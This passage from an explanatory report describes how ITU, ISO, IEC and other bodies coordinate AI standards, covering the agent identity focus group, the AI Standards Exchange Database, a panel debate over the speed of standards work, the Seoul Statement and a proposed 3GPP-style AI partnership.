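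| 20–29 January 2027 | Next full meeting of Study Group 17, planned for Geneva |

The 2025 summit may still have helped. Its workshop on AI security included a session on managing agents' identities, eight months before the first workshop in the table. But the study group seems to have been the main influence. Debora Comparin of the French technology company Thales now co-chairs the focus group with Amir Banifatemi. She also chairs one of the study group's working parties and was on the programme of the March workshop, according to ITU (2026). Onoe's visible contribution was a statement for the launch, in which he called the group "an open platform".

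The group works in English and by consensus, and it must give Study Group 17 a final report. So far ITU has announced the group and published its terms of reference, but the group has produced nothing for members to approve or companies to use.

Study Group 17 has started its own work without waiting for the report. By the end of June it had 25 pieces of work on AI agents, 17 of them new, and several also deal with identity. Members approved none of the 25 that month. The focus group is supposed to avoid subjects that a study group already covers, and the two chairs will settle any overlap case by case. There may be a lot of overlap, because Study Group 17 is already drafting a data model for agents' identities and the focus group plans to design the system around it.

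The Secure Identity Alliance credits the group's creation to a broad consensus of 42 member states and 400 participants from 54 countries. These figures closely match the attendance at Study Group 17's June meeting, which covered all of its security work, so they don't show how many people will work on agents.

The written proposals at that meeting came from a much narrower group. According to ITU, contributors from South Korea and China supplied about two-thirds of the 221 proposals on all subjects, and US contributors supplied one. American companies make many of the best-known AI agents, so a standard for agents will have trouble spreading if they ignore it. The focus group lets them take part without joining ITU-T. ITU's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026) records that Study Group 17 has also invited the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards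 for logging in to websites.

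## Coordinating with other standards bodies

ITU, the OpenID Foundation, and many other organizations write specifications for AI systems, and ITU has no authority over the others. Their standards may overlap or conflict. Suppose one standard for AI that reads chest scans requires counting errors per patient and another requires counting them per image. A manufacturer that needs to satisfy both has to run two sets of tests, and a hospital can't compare products tested in different ways.

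Five international bodies do much of the formal work:

| Body | Who takes part | Examples of its work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | Governments, companies, universities | AI in telecommunications networks, multimedia, security |
| ISO | One standards organization per country | General AI standards (with IEC), AI in health and finance |
| IEC | One national committee per country | General AI standards (with ISO), electrical equipment |
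| IEEE | Engineers and companies | Ethics and transparency of AI systems |
| IETF | Anyone who joins its mailing lists | A way for websites to state whether AI developers may use their content |

ISO and IEC write their general AI standards in a joint committee, SC 42, formed in 2017, according to ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026). The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organization should manage the AI it builds or uses, and auditors can certify that a company meets it.

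The division of labour is less clear in practice. In December 2025 ITU's members approved F.748.77, a framework for assessing the performance, reliability and security of foundation models, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. Study Group 17's guidelines on security benchmarking followed six months later. ISO and IEC already had a quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, before ITU approved its framework. The three texts may fit together well, but a company that wants to test a chatbot has to read them all to check whether they do.

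### The AI Standards Exchange Database

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members called for an exchange where standards bodies could share information about AI standards. The following month, ITU, ISO and IEC held the first International AI Standards Summit in New Delhi, alongside ITU's standardization assembly, and proposed to have a database ready by 2025. ITU built the database with IEEE, the IETF and the AI Standards Hub, a British project of the Alan Turing Institute and two national standards and measurement bodies.

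The database had more than 700 entries when it opened on 11 July 2025. IEEE supplied over 100 of them (IEEE, 2025). Each entry gives a text's title, publisher and status, the industry it applies to, and the human activity that the AI system automates. The entries include drafts, technical reports and guides, so there were fewer than 700 finished standards.

ITU explains that the database links to another page where the user can download a document or find out how to buy it. ITU gives away nearly all of its Recommendations, but ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards, so a clinic with little money could find the right standard but be unable to afford it.

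Jamoussi, Onoe's deputy, demonstrated a search at the launch, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). He asked a colleague to look for standards on AI for health and pointed out the filters for international standards and the human activity involved. He then selected IEEE as the publisher, and three standards came up, each with a link. The search might save a hospital manager an afternoon on publishers' websites, but she would still have to read the standards to learn whether any applied to the scanner she wanted to buy.

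ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* has grown to more than 870 entries. By July 2026, Onoe was also listing ETSI and South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) among its contributors. Some of the growth presumably comes from these organizations' existing standards, so it is a poor measure of how many new standards people are writing.

ITU does not appear to have published figures on how many people use the database. The closest evidence is a comment from Paul Gaskell, a British government official on the launch panel, who said that users of the AI Standards Hub's similar database found it helpful. The Hub still runs that database, which has more than 500 entries according to AI Standards Hub's *Standards Database*. Both databases are meant to help people sort out overlapping standards, and they probably share many entries.

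A catalogue of standards is probably most useful before anyone starts writing a new one. An expert who wants a standard for testing farm robots can check whether another body has already started one and join that work. Since before the database existed, ITU's coordination group on AI has kept a roadmap of machine learning standards from several bodies. ITU credits the roadmap with helping to identify overlaps and align the scope of projects. This is a self-assessment, but it is plausible.

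An empty search result in ITU's AI standards database may mean that no standard exists, or only that its publisher hasn't submitted an entry. Each body is left to apply for itself, according to ITU's *AI standards exchange database welcomes contributions*. Onoe wrote in 2026 that the database gives "a full picture of emerging AI standards", but the seven contributors he named don't include C2PA, the media provenance coalition.

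The catalogue is also little help in choosing between two standards. ITU's description of the entries includes a field for use cases, which might show that someone has tried a standard, but none for how many products follow it or how well it works. If two standards conflict, the members of at least one body have to agree to change theirs. ITU planned a steering committee of the contributing bodies to look after the database, but the committee can't tell any of them what to write in their standards.

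### The dispute over speed

Jamoussi presented the database at the start of a panel on how standards bodies could work together. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, criticized the typical standards development cycle as "not fit for purpose for what AI needs". He added that the large number of standards often confuses governments and companies, and suggested that the bodies meet regularly to discuss how their standards work in practice and to reduce overlap.

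Onoe, who had given his main-stage speech earlier that day, answered that AI is evolving very fast and that ITU, ISO and IEC had responded with new forms of collaboration: the multimedia authenticity work, the International AI Standards Summits and the database. Later he argued that technology now covers too many areas for any single organization to deal with, so standards bodies must complement one another. Jamoussi described Onoe's first answer as "collaboration with teeth". This description overstated the answer, in which Onoe had listed two reports, a series of conferences and a website.

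His answer is reasonable on overlap but weak on speed. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. ITU-T can approve a finished draft in about two months under its faster procedure, but the drafting often takes a year or more. ITU's members approved F.748.77 on 14 December 2025, but it wasn't published until 11 March 2026, 87 days later. A developer could easily release a new version of a model it covers in that time.

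Gill thought that standards bodies could become faster only by working together, because each has its own strengths. Cooperation can save time. If ISO and IEC have already agreed on a definition of reliability, for example, an ITU study group can adopt it instead of debating its own. But consulting other organizations also means waiting for their replies, and nothing on Onoe's list directly shortens drafting, the comment period or publication. ITU's members control the first two. Onoe himself could do the most to shorten the 87 days of publication, because TSB handles that stage.

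Reaching agreement unavoidably takes some time. Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, told the panel that standards bodies must not "break things" and must keep giving every member an equal voice. The International Chamber of Commerce paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) also argues that standards can evolve alongside AI, which helps them stay relevant. This argument is more convincing for some standards than for others. A method for measuring whether a model leaks personal data may be useful for many generations of models, while a list of known attacks may be out of date before members finish commenting on it.

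Metzger also called the database a stepping stone and said that standards bodies would "be measured against real outcomes", which is a better measure of success than the number of entries. (Digital Watch's transcript attributes these words to Gaskell, but Jamoussi had just called on Metzger, and the speaker says he is sitting next to Paul.) One such outcome would be that a manufacturer no longer has to run two sets of tests on the same scanner.

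Measuring this is difficult because it requires estimating what would have happened without the standard. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) proposed a way to evaluate such work for NIST, the US standards agency. Neither Onoe nor Metzger gave the panel any results of this kind.

### The Seoul Statement

The second International AI Standards Summit took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. In a press release from the opening morning, *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), ISO said there would be more than 300 participants from 65 countries. In ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), Onoe's office reported about 270 participants from 49 countries. The later figures are probably more accurate, since his staff wrote the report after the event.

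ITU, ISO and IEC used the occasion to issue the Seoul Statement, in which they made four commitments:

- to take account of AI's effects on people and society when they develop standards;
- to deepen the understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other;
- to strengthen an inclusive community that develops and applies AI standards;
- to improve cooperation between governments and companies on training.

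The first commitment responds to another of Gill's requests, that standards bodies move beyond a purely technical approach. None of the four commitments mentions speed or overlap, and the statement sets no deadlines or targets. The commitment on human rights is also cautious, as it does not promise to remove any of the obstacles to participation that the UN Human Rights Office had identified two years earlier.

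Onoe said in the press release that the statement called for "collaboration and consensus", which he described as exactly what drives ITU's standards work. Bjørn Berge, the deputy head of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of European states, also welcomed it. But in *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, he said that fighting the misuse of AI also takes regulation and education. He said law sets the principles and technical standards supply the detail. The Council's treaty on AI will bind the countries that ratify it.

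The Seoul Statement is not binding. Onoe's office sent it to ITU-T's advisory group in January 2026, and ITU's agenda lists it as "for information", so the members had nothing to approve. The three organizations still publish together. Their latest joint paper, which ITU announced on Onoe's web page, is about what the standards system offers for frontier AI, the most capable models.

### A partnership modelled on 3GPP

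In late 2026 three regional bodies, ETSI, TTA and Japan's Telecommunication Technology Committee (TTC), signed a letter of intent in Seoul to study an AI Partnership Project, according to TeleSemana's *ETSI, TTA y TTC firman una carta de intención* (2026). Industry would lead the project, which would be modelled on the mobile alliance 3GPP. The letter does not create the partnership or start any technical work. The three bodies have set no date for a decision and haven't yet said which technologies or test methods they would cover.

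In 3GPP, engineers from companies around the world write a single set of specifications, which the regional bodies then publish as their own standards. Under ITU's approach, each body writes separate standards and tries to coordinate with the rest. The 3GPP model is attractive because engineers settle their differences while drafting, so there should be fewer conflicting standards to reconcile afterwards.

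Bettina Funk, who chairs ETSI's general assembly, said that regions sometimes have different priorities for AI standards. She thought the three bodies could complement existing work and focus on practical needs. ETSI and TTA have cooperated since 1992 and can already adopt each other's standards, according to ETSI (2025).

Participation may be a problem. 3GPP's partners include bodies from the United States, China and India, but none of those bodies signed the letter. ITU is slower, but nearly every government already belongs to it, and it can bring in other UN agencies. Both are advantages for a test of medical AI that health ministries in poorer countries are supposed to trust.

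The plan also depends on AI companies wanting a common specification as much as phone makers did. Their reason to want one is strongest for agents, and the biggest companies already have somewhere to work on it. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic take part in the Agentic AI Foundation, according to *韓, 에이전틱 AI 글로벌 표준 경쟁 합류…ETRI, AAIF 가입* (박, 2026). The foundation handles specifications such as MCP, a protocol for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. ETRI, a South Korean research institute, has also joined. A new partnership would have to persuade these companies to bring their work to it, or find subjects the foundation doesn't cover.

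TeleSemana reported no response to the plan from ITU or Onoe. Onoe would have trouble objecting to it in principle, because he made his name with a 3GPP standard and told the 2025 panel that standards bodies should complement one another. ETSI and TTA also contribute to ITU's database. But if the partnership succeeded, companies might do the most important drafting there and leave ITU-T the subjects that interest them less.

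ITU has since signed its own letter of intent with GSMA, the mobile industry association. The letter concerns open AI for telecommunications and centres on a programme called Open Telco AI, according to de Looper (2026) in *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI*. Like the letter from ETSI, TTA and TTC, it has no timetable. It is also non-binding and has no funding yet.
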